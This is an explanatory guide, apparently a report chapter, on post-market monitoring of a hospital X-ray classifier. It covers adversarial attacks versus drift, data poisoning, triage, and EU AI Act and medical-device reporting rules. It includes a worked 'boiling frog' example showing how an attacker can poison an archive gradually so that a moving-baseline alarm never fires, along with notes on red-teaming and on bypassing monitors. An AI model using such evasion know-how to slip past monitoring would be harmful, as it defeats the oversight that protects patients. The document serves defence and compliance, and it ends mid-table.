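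Layering checks helps if they fail independently. Three independent checks that each stop half of all attacks would let through one attack in eight. But an attacker who can test against the whole product can look for an input that passes all three. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks also defeated combinations of detectors. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues for layers that use different kinds of evidence, such as where a text came from as well as how it is worded. An attacker can easily reword a text but may find it much harder to fake its origin.

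Attackers also learn less if the product gives no sign that it has detected them. This is awkward in medicine, because doctors would be relying on a result that the company already suspected. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory on Chinese companies that copy American models. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the advisory recommends subtly altering the answers to suspected copying attempts so that they are less useful for training. A medical provider should not do this, because at the false-alarm rate in the example above, 99.9% of the altered answers would go to innocent users.

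### How a provider learns of new attacks

In a red-team exercise, testers attack a product as a real attacker would, so the provider can find out what its monitoring misses. Six people who fully understood how Brown and colleagues' monitor worked attacked successive versions of it for two months. They found that renaming files could scatter one attack across several groups and delay the review. Brown and colleagues then changed the monitor to consider related groups together.

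A provider can also plant attacks to test how well its monitoring detects them. Suppose a tester secretly submits 20 attacked X-rays under dummy patient records, and the monitoring detects all 20. The provider can then be 95% confident that its monitoring would miss fewer than 14% of attacks of that kind, though it learns little about other kinds.

Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws, bring in people with different ideas. Anyone with a copy of an unhardened classifier can generate thousands of adversarial examples, so it makes more sense to pay for a new method of attack or a way around the monitoring than for individual examples.

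Researchers also need a safe way to report flaws even if the company offers no bounty. The company should publish a contact address and promise not to sue people who test in good faith. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how to receive such reports. Software researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. That may be too short for AI because, as Musser and colleagues point out, a repair may require retraining or may not be possible. They expect some companies to keep systems with known flaws in service and try to limit the damage.

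Public collections describe attacks on other companies' products. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue sorts techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve and includes case studies. The X-ray company could record which part of its monitoring, if any, would detect each technique. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm caused by AI systems, largely from the news, so it is a poor guide to attacks that caused no visible harm or that the victim kept quiet.

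Companies in the same industry can warn each other before an attack becomes public. Anthropic shared technical indicators from the copying campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and partners who had seen the same activity sometimes helped it identify who was responsible. Hospitals and device makers can share security warnings through Health-ISAC, a membership organisation. A description of the attackers' method stays useful for longer than a list of hostile accounts, which goes out of date quickly because attackers replace banned accounts.

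### Logs and privacy law

When a provider learns of a new attack, it can check whether the attack has already been used on its own product only if it has kept suitable logs. For each X-ray, the provider should record the time, the hospital and user account, the scanner and its software version, the hash of the model, the score, and any alarm along with the reviewer's decision. For an agent, the log should also include the documents the model read and every action it requested. Under CEN-CENELEC's draft, an event that could have compromised a system is an incident even if it did no harm, so the provider should log blocked attempts too. To search past images for a newly discovered alteration, the provider needs the images or very detailed summaries of them.

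The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months may be too short if someone discovers a backdoor two years after release.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete the data when they no longer need them, and it sets stricter rules for health data. Security is a legitimate reason to process personal data under the GDPR, but it would hardly justify keeping every X-ray indefinitely. The GDPR may still apply to the images after patients' names are replaced with codes, because someone may be able to link the codes to the patients.

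Some customers also forbid a supplier's staff to read their inputs. Faulkner and colleagues tested whether a separate model could check a guardrail's decisions instead. For the weakest guardrail, assuming that every decision was right would have been correct 58% of the time, while a checking model that read the full text was correct 84% of the time. In the strictest setting, no model could read the text either, so the researchers used noisy fingerprints designed to hide the content. Across the three guardrails, the checking model's accuracy then ranged from half a percentage point worse than assuming the guardrail was right to three points better.

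The X-ray company could instead run its input checks inside each hospital and collect only the alarms. The images would never leave the hospital, which reduces the privacy risk. But the company could no longer compare images from different hospitals, so if an attacker tried the same alteration at ten of them, the company might treat the ten alarms as unrelated.

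## Telling an attack from drift and responding to each

The cause of an alarm is seldom clear from the alarm alone. Suppose radiologists at one of the 40 hospitals confirm 25 collapsed lungs in a month, and the X-ray classifier missed nine of them. At its usual sensitivity of 90%, it would miss two or three. Nine or more misses would occur by chance in about one in 2,200 monthly results, or once every four or five years across all the hospitals, so something has probably changed. The cause could be new scanner software or someone altering images in the hospital's archive.

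The people who could tell an attack from drift often work in separate teams. A company's security staff see logins, network traffic and file changes, while its data scientists see scores, image statistics and confirmed diagnoses. The security staff might notice a new maintenance account at the hospital and see nothing wrong with it, while the data scientists might notice the fall in sensitivity and start planning to retrain the model. Neither team has a reason to ask whether anyone used the new account to access or alter the missed images. A simple remedy is to keep one shared record per alarm, which stays open until both teams have added what they know.

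### Why the wrong remedy can do harm

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data. If new scanner software has blurred the images, a few thousand blurred images with correct labels will probably restore the lost sensitivity. But if an attacker has been slipping mislabelled images into that data, retraining carries the corruption from the stored files into the model's weights. An attacker might even degrade performance to prompt the company to retrain.

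Mistaking drift for an attack is also harmful. A company that blames an attacker for changes caused by a new scanner may spend weeks on a security investigation while the classifier continues to miss sick patients.

| Response | If the cause is drift | If the cause is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on recent data | Usually helps, if the labels are right | Can build poisoned data into the model |
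| Return to the previous version | Helps only if the latest update caused the fall | Removes a recent backdoor, but seldom stops altered inputs |
| Lower the threshold for flagging | Finds more cases, with more false alarms | Forces the attacker to make slightly larger changes |
| Block an account or data source | Takes the product away from honest users | Works until the attacker finds another way in |

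### Opponents who keep changing their behaviour

In some fields, attacks cause the drift. Spammers, fraudsters and malware authors see what gets blocked and change their methods, which changes the data. This is called adversarial drift. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues described it in 2004 as a game in which the classifier and its opponents keep responding to each other.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *TESSERACT*, examined its effect on detectors of malicious Android apps. Researchers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 for such detectors. (F1 combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Many of the tests had divided the apps at random, so detectors could train on malware newer than the samples they were tested on. Pendlebury and colleagues trained three detectors on older apps and tested them on apps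 from the following two years. The average F1 scores were only about 0.3 to 0.65. Ordinary changes in how people write apps contributed to the fall, and the study doesn't separate them from deliberate evasion. The X-ray company can still use the method. Training on images up to a certain date and testing on later ones would give it a far better idea of how its classifier will age.

Late labels are a further problem in fraud detection. Investigators can check only a few suspicious card payments each day, and the rest are labelled weeks later, when customers complain. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied more than 75 million transactions made over three years. They trained one model on the investigators' recent findings and another on the older labels, then combined the two scores. This worked better than pooling all the data.

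A bank facing such opponents is always under attack, so it has to protect the retraining process rather than postpone retraining until it is sure that nobody is attacking.

### Poisoning in small steps

Spam filters learn from the mail they receive, so anyone who can send an email can contribute to their training data. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on a filter called SpamBayes that used messages full of ordinary words. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless.

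A patient attacker can avoid any sudden change. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied detectors of unusual network traffic that retrained every week in *ANTIDOTE*. In what they called a "boiling frog" attack, an attacker could add slightly more junk traffic each week and gradually shift what the detector treated as normal.

The same tactic works against a drift alarm with a moving baseline. Suppose someone with access to one hospital's archive wants to plant a backdoor that a small bright mark triggers. The company tracks the share of images with such a mark, x(t), and raises an alarm if it is more than 3 percentage points above a baseline b(t). Each month the baseline moves a fifth of the way towards the latest figure:

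b(t + 1) = 0.8 b(t) + 0.2 x(t).

The attacker marks just enough images to stay at the limit, so x(t) = b(t) + 3, and the baseline rises by 0.6 points a month. In the first month, 15 of the hospital's 500 images carry the mark. In the 24th month, 84 do. By then the archive contains almost 1,200 marked images, and the alarm has never gone off. If the company had frozen the baseline before the attack began, the alarm would have gone off in the second month.

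Legitimate changes also accumulate against a frozen reference set, so after a few years it may raise an alarm every month. A provider can run a frozen and a moving baseline together. If only the frozen one raises an alarm, something has changed slowly, and a person should find out what before anyone resets it.

Provenance checks cover the data themselves. If the records of where training images came from also show which accounts have since opened each file, the company can remove every image that a compromised account has opened. A digital signature added by the scanner would reveal any later change to an image, but not a false label.

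Nelson and colleagues proposed testing new training data before accepting them. The provider trains the model with and without a batch, compares the two versions on trusted data, and rejects the batch if it makes the model worse. This works well against crude poisoning, but it misses backdoors and can miss a campaign that spreads its effect over many small batches. Radiologists could also review the images that the model flags when trained without the batch but not when trained with it, which are far fewer than the images in the whole test set.

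Quarantining new images also helps, because a company that discovers a break-in in May can still discard images collected in March. But the delay harms patients if the cause turns out to be drift. In the earlier example of new scanners at ten hospitals, the classifier missed 50 extra cases a month, so a three-month quarantine would mean 150 more misses. A short quarantine followed by a proper review seems better for medical products, and a longer one may suit data from strangers.

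### Triage

The company should first preserve the evidence, meaning the logs, the model file, the software around it and the images in question. Many scanners keep their own copies of images only for a limited time, so the company should ask the hospital for those copies on the day of the alarm. Five checks then help to separate the possible causes.

1. **Sources affected.** Drift tends to follow equipment, software or groups of patients. An attack follows access, such as one account, one archive or one data supplier.
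2. **Timing.** The company compares the date of the first bad results with the dates of software updates, new guidelines and new accounts. A gradual start does not rule out an attack.
3. **Distance from the decision boundary.** Mild drift mostly changes the answers for cases that were already close to the threshold. An attack can change the answer for an obvious case, and an attacker who stops as soon as the answer flips leaves a score just past the threshold. Large, obvious collapsed lungs that score barely too low to be flagged are therefore suspicious.
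4. **Who gains.** A clear beneficiary is a useful clue in insurance or lending. The lack of one means little, because a saboteur may have no visible motive.
5. **Held-back data.** If a change in the scanner software is to blame, applying the same change to old test images should produce a similar fall in sensitivity.

Most single clues are weaker evidence of an attack than they seem, because attacks are rare. If one alarm in a hundred comes from an attack, a clue ten times as likely under an attack as under drift raises the probability of an attack to about 9%. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to about 50%. Even 9% justifies saving the evidence and keeping the affected images out of the training data for now.

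The hospital with nine misses is a good test case because the timing fits both drift and an attack. All nine came after the 4th of the month, when a contractor installed new software on the scanners and received an account on the image archive. The software could have caused drift, and the account could have allowed an attack.

At six other hospitals that installed the same software, the classifier missed 24 of 150 collapsed lungs, or 16%, compared with the usual 10%. When the company applies the new software's image processing to the 400 collapsed-lung images from its release test, the classifier misses 64, also 16%. The software is clearly raising the miss rate, but it doesn't fully explain the alarm. At a miss rate of 16%, the first hospital should have had four misses, and nine or more would occur only about once in 80 months.

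A radiologist reviews the nine images and finds large, obvious collapsed lungs in four. The company compares all nine with the copies still on the scanners. Five are identical, but the four with obvious collapses differ by up to two grey levels per pixel, and the classifier flags the scanner copies of those four. Someone altered the four images after they left the scanner.

The hospital therefore had drift and an attack in the same month. If the company had stopped investigating after confirming the software problem, it would have retrained on images from an archive that an intruder could still change.

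### Containing the problem and restoring the service

The hospital and the company contain the attack before anyone repairs the model. The hospital closes the contractor's account and sends images to the classifier straight from the scanners, bypassing the archive. The company stops collecting training data from it.

As long as the fault only causes misses, it may be safer to keep the classifier on and warn radiologists that an unflagged image could be a case it missed. The classifier still flagged 16 of the 25 cases, and those patients would lose their earlier reading if it were switched off and radiologists read the images in order of arrival. Switching off makes more sense when a product acts without human review, or when the company can't tell which outputs to trust.

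Rolling back to the previous version would achieve little here, because the drift came from the scanners and because altered images that fool one version of a model often fool the version before it. Rollback is the right response when an update caused the problem. The company then has to restore the matching threshold and image-processing software along with the weights. If the cause is poisoning, it also has to go back to a version older than the first suspect data, which requires a record of the data used to train each version.

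Corrective action has to address both causes. For the drift, the company can retrain on images from all seven hospitals with the new software, after checking them against the scanners' copies. For the attack, it can have the scanners sign each image and make the classifier reject images with an invalid signature. Restoring the four altered files would repair the damage but would not be a corrective action, because the next intruder could alter files in the same way.

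Retesting should cover the frozen test set, images from the new software and fresh attacks on the new version. The company also needs evidence from daily use. It would need about 179 confirmed cases to distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 84%, with the same error rates as in the audits described earlier. The seven hospitals together would supply that many in one month, while a single hospital would take seven months.

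Deployers need to know early which versions and dates the problem affects and what their staff should do. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the EU's law on medical devices, requires a manufacturer that takes corrective action for safety reasons to send users a "field safety notice". The notice must explain the reasons clearly, without understating the risk, and list everything users must do. Except in urgent cases, the manufacturer reports the action to the authorities first and lets them comment on a draft. The notice also goes into a public database, so the manufacturer should assume the attacker will read it.

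Investigators can destroy evidence by repairing the system too soon. Article 73 of the AI Act, on serious incidents, requires a provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates, overwritten training data and changed log files as examples of such alterations. Retraining the classifier could involve all three. The device regulation contains nearly the same rule.

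### Deadlines for reporting a serious incident

Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, lists three deadlines. Device law has the same three periods, but different events trigger them.

| Report no later than | AI Act, Article 73 | Device regulation, Article 87 |
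|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious threat to public health |
| 10 days | Death of a person | Death, or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health |
| 15 days | Any other serious incident | Any other serious incident |

These deadlines are outer limits. Under the AI Act, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, or, in the case of a death, as soon as it suspects one. It may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. So the X-ray company doesn't have to determine whether an attack or drift caused a patient's injury before reporting it, and usually couldn't in the time allowed.

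It is less clear when the reporting period starts. Under Article 73, it starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The Commission's draft is inconsistent, because one passage mentions only the provider's awareness, while another, on critical infrastructure, mentions the provider's or the deployer's. The draft also gives deployers 24 hours to tell the provider. A cautious company would count from the day the hospital became aware of the incident.

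The Article 73 duty starts on the same dates as the other high-risk rules, December 2027 and August 2028, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The Commission was due to issue its guidance by August 2025 but published only a draft that September. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which the Future of Privacy Forum wrote after the July 2026 amendments, reports that the final version had still not appeared.

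### Whether an attack or a slow decline counts

Under the AI Act, an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because the definition depends on the result, an attack that the provider blocks before it causes any of these is not a serious incident.

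The draft guidance doesn't discuss attacks on models, and one passage could cause disputes. The Commission would limit causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or in a reasonably foreseeable way, and would exclude "unexpected use" and errors by users. A provider might argue that this excludes use by an intruder with a stolen login, but the argument looks weak. Article 15 lists data poisoning and adversarial examples, so a provider can hardly call them unforeseeable.

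A slow decline is harder to classify. The draft counts "significant drops in accuracy" as an incident or malfunction, but a drop is reportable only if it causes one of the four kinds of harm. Under the draft, a drop causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it.

Under that test, the company could argue that a gradual decline probably didn't harm any particular patient. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% across all 40 hospitals, the classifier misses 150 cases a month instead of 100. The decline causes 50 additional misses every month, but any one of the 150 has only a one in three chance of being due to it. That chance exceeds one half only when misses more than double, which happens when sensitivity falls below 80%.

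The company can't use that argument if each miss counts as a separate incident, and the draft lists "misclassifications" alongside drops in accuracy. The causal test then applies to each wrong answer. The Commission gives the example of a system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. With the X-ray classifier, the harm comes from delay, so the company has to ask whether a prompt reading would probably have prevented it.

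For the X-ray company, most of this will matter less than device law. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights, such as when poisoned data makes the classifier miss collapsed lungs mainly in patients of one ethnic group. The draft adds that only significant, large-scale interference with these rights should be reportable. Providers of recruitment software have to apply the same test when drift makes their product reject more women.

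Manufacturers report injuries to patients under the device regulation, which already applies and covers more cases. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it. It must also consider what might have happened without intervention, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2023-3* (2026), a consultancy's summary of official guidance. If an AI system misses a collapsed lung and a radiologist happens to catch it in time, the incident may therefore still be reportable.

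Device law also has a procedure that suits slow decline. The law counts any deterioration in a device's performance as an incident, and manufacturers must report a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not individually serious if the rise could make the risks unacceptable compared with the benefits. The MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend reporting* (2024), a draft from the EU's advisory group on medical devices, states that manufacturers should set the thresholds in advance and count events worldwide. If a new type of incident isn't in the risk analysis, the manufacturer must analyse it, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and include that type of incident in later trends.

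A rise from 100 to 150 misses a month is about five times the usual random variation, so it would be clearly significant. But the company can count only the misses it hears about, so its records may show no trend unless it audits a labelled sample.

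## Planning for risks that no standard names

A risk register lists what could go wrong with a product, usually with scores for how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do. Companies use registers to decide where to spend money on safety. A register can include only risks that someone has thought of, and attacks are hard to score even when they are listed.

### How a register can mislead

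In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) tried to make registers for AI more complete. They compiled 24 hazards from the research literature, including data poisoning, lack of robustness, data drift and concept drift. At each stage of a product's life, a team takes the hazards that can arise at that stage, drops those irrelevant to the product, and sets a measure and an acceptable limit for each of the rest. The team must record why it drops a hazard.

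The researchers tried this on a neural network that detects a type of power-grid fault that is hard to find and can start wildfires. The network analyses voltage and current measurements and alerts a human, who decides what to do. The trial was a simulation based on four hours of interviews with the project's lead data scientist and domain expert. Adversarial data were rated "extremely unlikely", because an attacker would need extreme effort to create the data and get them into the system. The team would test the network against noisy measurements instead.

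The rating may well have been right. Someone who can falsify a grid's measurements can probably do simpler and worse things, such as opening circuit breakers. But an attacker has to both create the false data and get them into the system, and the first step has become much easier since 2023, now that AI agents can write new attack algorithms. The grid operator's network security still keeps attackers out, but the developers of the fault detector may have no control over it. Testing with noise is also a poor substitute for testing with attacks, as the linear X-ray example showed.

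The framework also lists lack of robustness only under the modelling stage, so a team that repeats the process after release would not reconsider it. Drift is listed under the monitoring stage. To detect it, the case study proposes comparing new data with the training data at regular intervals, but it doesn't set an interval or a limit.

Risk scores can be misleading. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and many registers multiply the two. Suppose a missed fault starts a wildfire only on the driest 5% of days. If the detector fails at random, one missed fault in 20 falls on such a day. But an attacker can wait for one of those days, so a register that uses the average harm of a missed fault understates the harm from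 an attack by a factor of 20. A low score can also make an attack more likely if the company leaves out a defence because of it.

A company can record the assumption that makes an attack seem unlikely and the events that would prove it wrong. For the grid, the assumption might be that only the operator's staff can write to the stream of measurements. A new remote connection or a break-in at a similar company would be a reason to reconsider that assumption. The written reasons that Schnitzer and colleagues require are a good start for such a record.

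Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, accept that nobody can estimate the likelihood of many hazards for new kinds of model. They recommend building test scenarios from known classes of failure, such as distribution shift and the misuse of software tools, and updating the scenarios as new attacks appear. They also suggest that standards could require providers to publish which functions and interactions they haven't yet tested, with a schedule for testing them.

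### What 3,000 trials without a failure prove

Testing can reveal hazards that nobody listed, but a perfect result proves less than it seems to. Suppose the X-ray company worries that its software might attach a result to the wrong patient. It processes 3,000 test images and this never happens. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, solves

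(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 trials, the failure rate could therefore still be 0.1%. Across the 40 hospitals, that would be 20 mixed-up results a month. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the company would need three million trials without a failure, which is more than 12 years of images from all the hospitals.

Like any test score, the limit holds only if future images resemble the test images. A gap of 2 percentage points between the two distributions would raise it from 0.1% to 2.1%. A small, unmeasured drift can therefore affect the limit far more than the number of trials does.

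The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the company tries 30 attack methods on 100 images each, and all 3,000 attempts fail. If a method usually works on most images or on none, the company has effectively run only 30 trials, so the upper limit on the share of methods that would succeed is about 9.5%. That limit applies only to methods like the 30 tested, so it doesn't cover methods invented next year.

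### Searching for unknown hazards

Carmakers have a standard for harm that occurs even though nothing is broken, as when a camera mistakes a white lorry for the sky. ISO 21448 sorts driving situations into four areas. The same division works for X-rays:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: ordinary images from familiar scanners | Area 2: images in which a chest drain misleads the classifier |
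| Unknown | Area 4: an untested scanner that turns out to cause no trouble | Area 3: a software update that will blur the edge of the lung |

The manufacturer first describes what the product should do and where. It lists the product's weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, then improves the design or restricts its use until the known hazards are acceptably small. Next it searches for unknown hazards with random tests, simulations and trials in real traffic. Each discovery moves a situation from area 3 to area 2, and the manufacturer then treats it like the other known hazards. The manufacturer releases the product when it has evidence that both areas are small enough, and continues to monitor it afterwards.

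Area 3 can be partly measured. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a formula, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. Suppose radiologists review 200 of the classifier's misses and sort them by cause, and 12 causes appear exactly once. The chance that the next miss has a cause not yet on the list is about 12/200, or 6%. At 100 misses a month, the company should expect about six with a new cause. If the estimate falls over time, the search is working, but a rise may mean that something has changed.

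Any provider can use the four areas of ISO 21448 and keep count of surprises. The driving scenarios apply only to road traffic, and few companies can match the millions of kilometres that carmakers drive or simulate. ISO 21448 also excludes deliberate attacks, which carmakers handle under a separate cybersecurity standard. Drift can make a known safe situation hazardous, so a provider can't treat any situation as permanently safe.

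System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the harm rather than a list of causes. For the X-ray classifier, the harm might be that a patient with a collapsed lung waits too long for a diagnosis. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. The company sets the classifier's weights and threshold, the classifier sets the order in which the radiologist reads images, and the radiologist reports to the treating doctor.

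The analyst then considers how each control action could do harm. A flag might be missing when a lung has collapsed, or a false flag might push a sicker patient down the list. The flag might arrive after the radiologist has finished the list, or disappear before anyone opens the image. The analyst works out what could cause each of these failures and what would prevent it.

A blurred image, an altered image and a wrongly set threshold all lead to the same missing flag, and so would an attack that nobody has invented yet. The diagram also shows that the hospitals send no diagnoses back to the company, so the company would not learn of any of these failures. It can arrange to receive the diagnoses without knowing which failure will happen.

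STPA suits most products in which people and software direct each other, including recruitment and credit-scoring tools. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because the supplier doesn't know who will act on the answers. It gives no probabilities, and analysts can't use it to find out why a network misreads a particular image. The results also depend on the analysts' skill.

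UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, requires an assurance case. This is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, built from claims that are each supported by evidence. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim still holds.

The X-ray company's argument would probably include the claim that radiologists read every unflagged image within four hours, since this makes a missed flag tolerable. An indicator could be the share of unflagged images read within four hours, with a threshold of 99%. If radiologists come to trust the classifier and leave unflagged images until the next morning, the indicator will drop below the threshold, even though the classifier is as accurate as before and neither a drift test nor an attack detector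 would reveal the delay.

Assurance cases work for almost any product, and Bisconti and Galisai recommend updating them whenever the provider retrains the model or the operating conditions change. But UL 4600 doesn't set pass marks, and many of its detailed prompts concern vehicles. Another limitation is that indicators can only test claims that somebody wrote down.

### The monitoring plan under Article 72

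Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to base their post-market monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The plan must provide for collecting data from deployers or other sources on the system's performance throughout its life. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, such as a language model that summarises referral letters for it.

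The Commission originally had until February 2026 to adopt a binding template for these plans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed that requirement. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, which, according to the recitals, lets providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. For recruitment and credit scoring, the guidance is due only three months before the main duties begin, so those providers will have to draft their plans without it.

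Medical device makers may add the missing elements to the monitoring plan they already have under device law, as long as this gives equivalent protection. The paragraph that allows this still refers to "using the template", which is hard to reconcile with the template being voluntary. The X-ray company should compare its plan with the template once it is published.

The start date is also open to dispute. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which Article 72 began to apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment partly supports this date, because it postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply it is hard to see whom Article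 72 could bind. The date matters little to the X-ray company, because device law already requires it to monitor its product.

### Scanning research and setting triggers

A plan for unknown risks needs someone to look for them. The draft of EN 18286 requires a person responsible for following the state of the art, but a company can satisfy that by putting a name in a document. For the role to work in practice, the company would need to give this person a fixed amount of time, say two hours a week, a list of sources (research papers, public catalogues of attacks, and warnings from other companies), and a deputy for holidays.

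For each new attack or type of drift, the scanner could log whether it could reach the product, whether current monitoring would detect it, and how long a test on a copy of the product would take. The log should include rejected items and the reasons for rejecting them. If a rejected attack later succeeds, the company can find out which assumption was wrong.

Prompt injection shows how much time a company can gain by scanning research. Researchers described the attack publicly in September 2022, and the draft European cybersecurity standard that defines it went out for comment in May 2026. A company that used a language model in its product and followed the research could have started work more than three and a half years before the draft appeared. Scanning can't find an attack that criminals discover first and keep secret, so the company still needs to monitor outcomes.

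Someone also has to decide when a discovery justifies more than a log entry. Bisconti and Galisai warn that repeating a full evaluation after every change can cost too much. They recommend that the provider decide in advance what to monitor continuously, what to test at intervals, and which changes require formal reassessment. Setting these rules early also makes it harder for a manager with a deadline to explain away an alarm.

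Most of the triggers come from the assumptions in the register. The X-ray company might reassess its classifier when a hospital serves a group of patients that the test set lacks, when an outside firm gains access to an image archive, when a published attack works on a copy of the product, or when doctors change what they count as a collapsed lung.

### Suppliers that change their models

If the company uses another firm's language model, a trigger is useless unless the company learns of the change. Article 25(4) of the Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. It doesn't explicitly require notice of changes, so the company has to ask for that. Useful terms would include:

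- a fixed version of the model, with at least 60 days' notice before the supplier retires it
- notice of changes to hidden instructions and request routing as well as to the weights
- access to the old and new versions side by side for testing
- prompt warning of any security breach that could affect the model.

The 2026 amendment made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The new provision covers "providers and operators", but the Act's definition of an operator doesn't mention component suppliers. A firm that only labels images might therefore escape the fine while its customer pays. Suppliers of free and open-source components don't need to sign an agreement unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If the X-ray company builds on a free image network, it has to keep its own copy and check for reported flaws itself.

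A small company may have little chance of negotiating these terms with a large AI developer. The Act allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model contract terms, which could help. Even a good contract depends on the supplier noticing and reporting its own changes, so the company should also regularly send the model a fixed set of test letters. The draft of EN 18286 requires providers to keep supplied components under the control of their quality management system. A company would probably struggle to do this for a model that the supplier can alter without telling anyone.

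### Hospitals that hold the data

Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems, such as hospitals, must make sure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and inform the provider where relevant, so the instructions largely determine how much monitoring a hospital has to do. If the instructions don't require the hospital to send diagnoses to the provider, it can reasonably send none.

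The draft standard asks providers to consider including technical monitoring requirements, recommended tools, and the skills the deployer's staff will need. The X-ray company could supply a small program that runs inside the hospital, matches flags to final diagnoses, and sends back only monthly counts of cases and misses. The instructions could also require the hospital to report new scanners, scanner software and archive accounts within five working days. Hospitals are busy, so the company should ask for as little manual work as possible and treat missing reports as a warning sign.

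Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend a system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions. This is sensible for a product that acts alone, but suspending the X-ray classifier could delay the diagnoses of patients whose lungs it still flags correctly. A hospital might also be slower to look for problems if it expects to lose the classifier when it finds them. The company could reduce the harm from suspension by explaining in its instructions how to work safely without the classifier.

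### Changes planned in advance

When monitoring reveals a problem, the provider usually has to change the model, and that change can require a new conformity assessment. Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), advises providers to distinguish substantial, non-substantial and pre-determined changes, and says a substantial change may require repeating all or part of the assessment. European guidelines on substantial modification are in preparation, according to a Commission list on the parliamentary document site IPEX.

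A provider can avoid some of this delay by planning changes before release. Clause 9.3.4 of draft EN 18286 describes how to do this, and its approach closely resembles the change control plans that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for medical devices. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA express authority to approve such plans.

| | FDA change control plan | Draft EN 18286, clause 9.3.4 |
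|---|---|---|
| Content | The planned modifications | The pre-determined changes and their expected effect on performance |
| Method | A protocol for data, retraining, testing and updates | A step-by-step procedure with data, tests and acceptance limits |
| Consequences | The benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together | The risks of each change, its effect on the others, and the cumulative impact |
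| Approval | The FDA reviews the plan before the product goes on sale | The provider or an outside assessor covers it in the conformity assessment |

The draft mentions systems that learn continuously but also allows for "other situations", so the clause could cover the X-ray company's periodic retraining. The company might plan to retrain every six months on images from new scanners, without changing the network's design. It would release a new version only if, on the frozen test set, sensitivity stayed at or above 90% and specificity at or above 88%.

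Small losses can add up over several updates, as they do with slow drift, so the company should compare each version with both the original and the previous one. The plan also may not settle every legal question. Older products are exempt until their design changes significantly, but that rule uses a different test, and the Act doesn't state that a product keeps its exemption after a pre-determined change.

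Planned changes are better suited to drift than to new attacks. A provider can expect hospitals to buy new scanners and can specify the data and tests for retraining, but it can't describe the repair for an attack it has never seen. It could try to get advance approval for a general response, such as adversarial training with newly published methods, as long as accuracy on ordinary images stays within stated limits. The FDA might reject this as too vague because it asks for specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify. European assessors don't have an established practice yet.

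### A one-page plan

The X-ray company could summarise its monitoring on one page. Most of the statistical limits below come from the calculations in the earlier sections.

| Signal | Threshold | Owner | Action |
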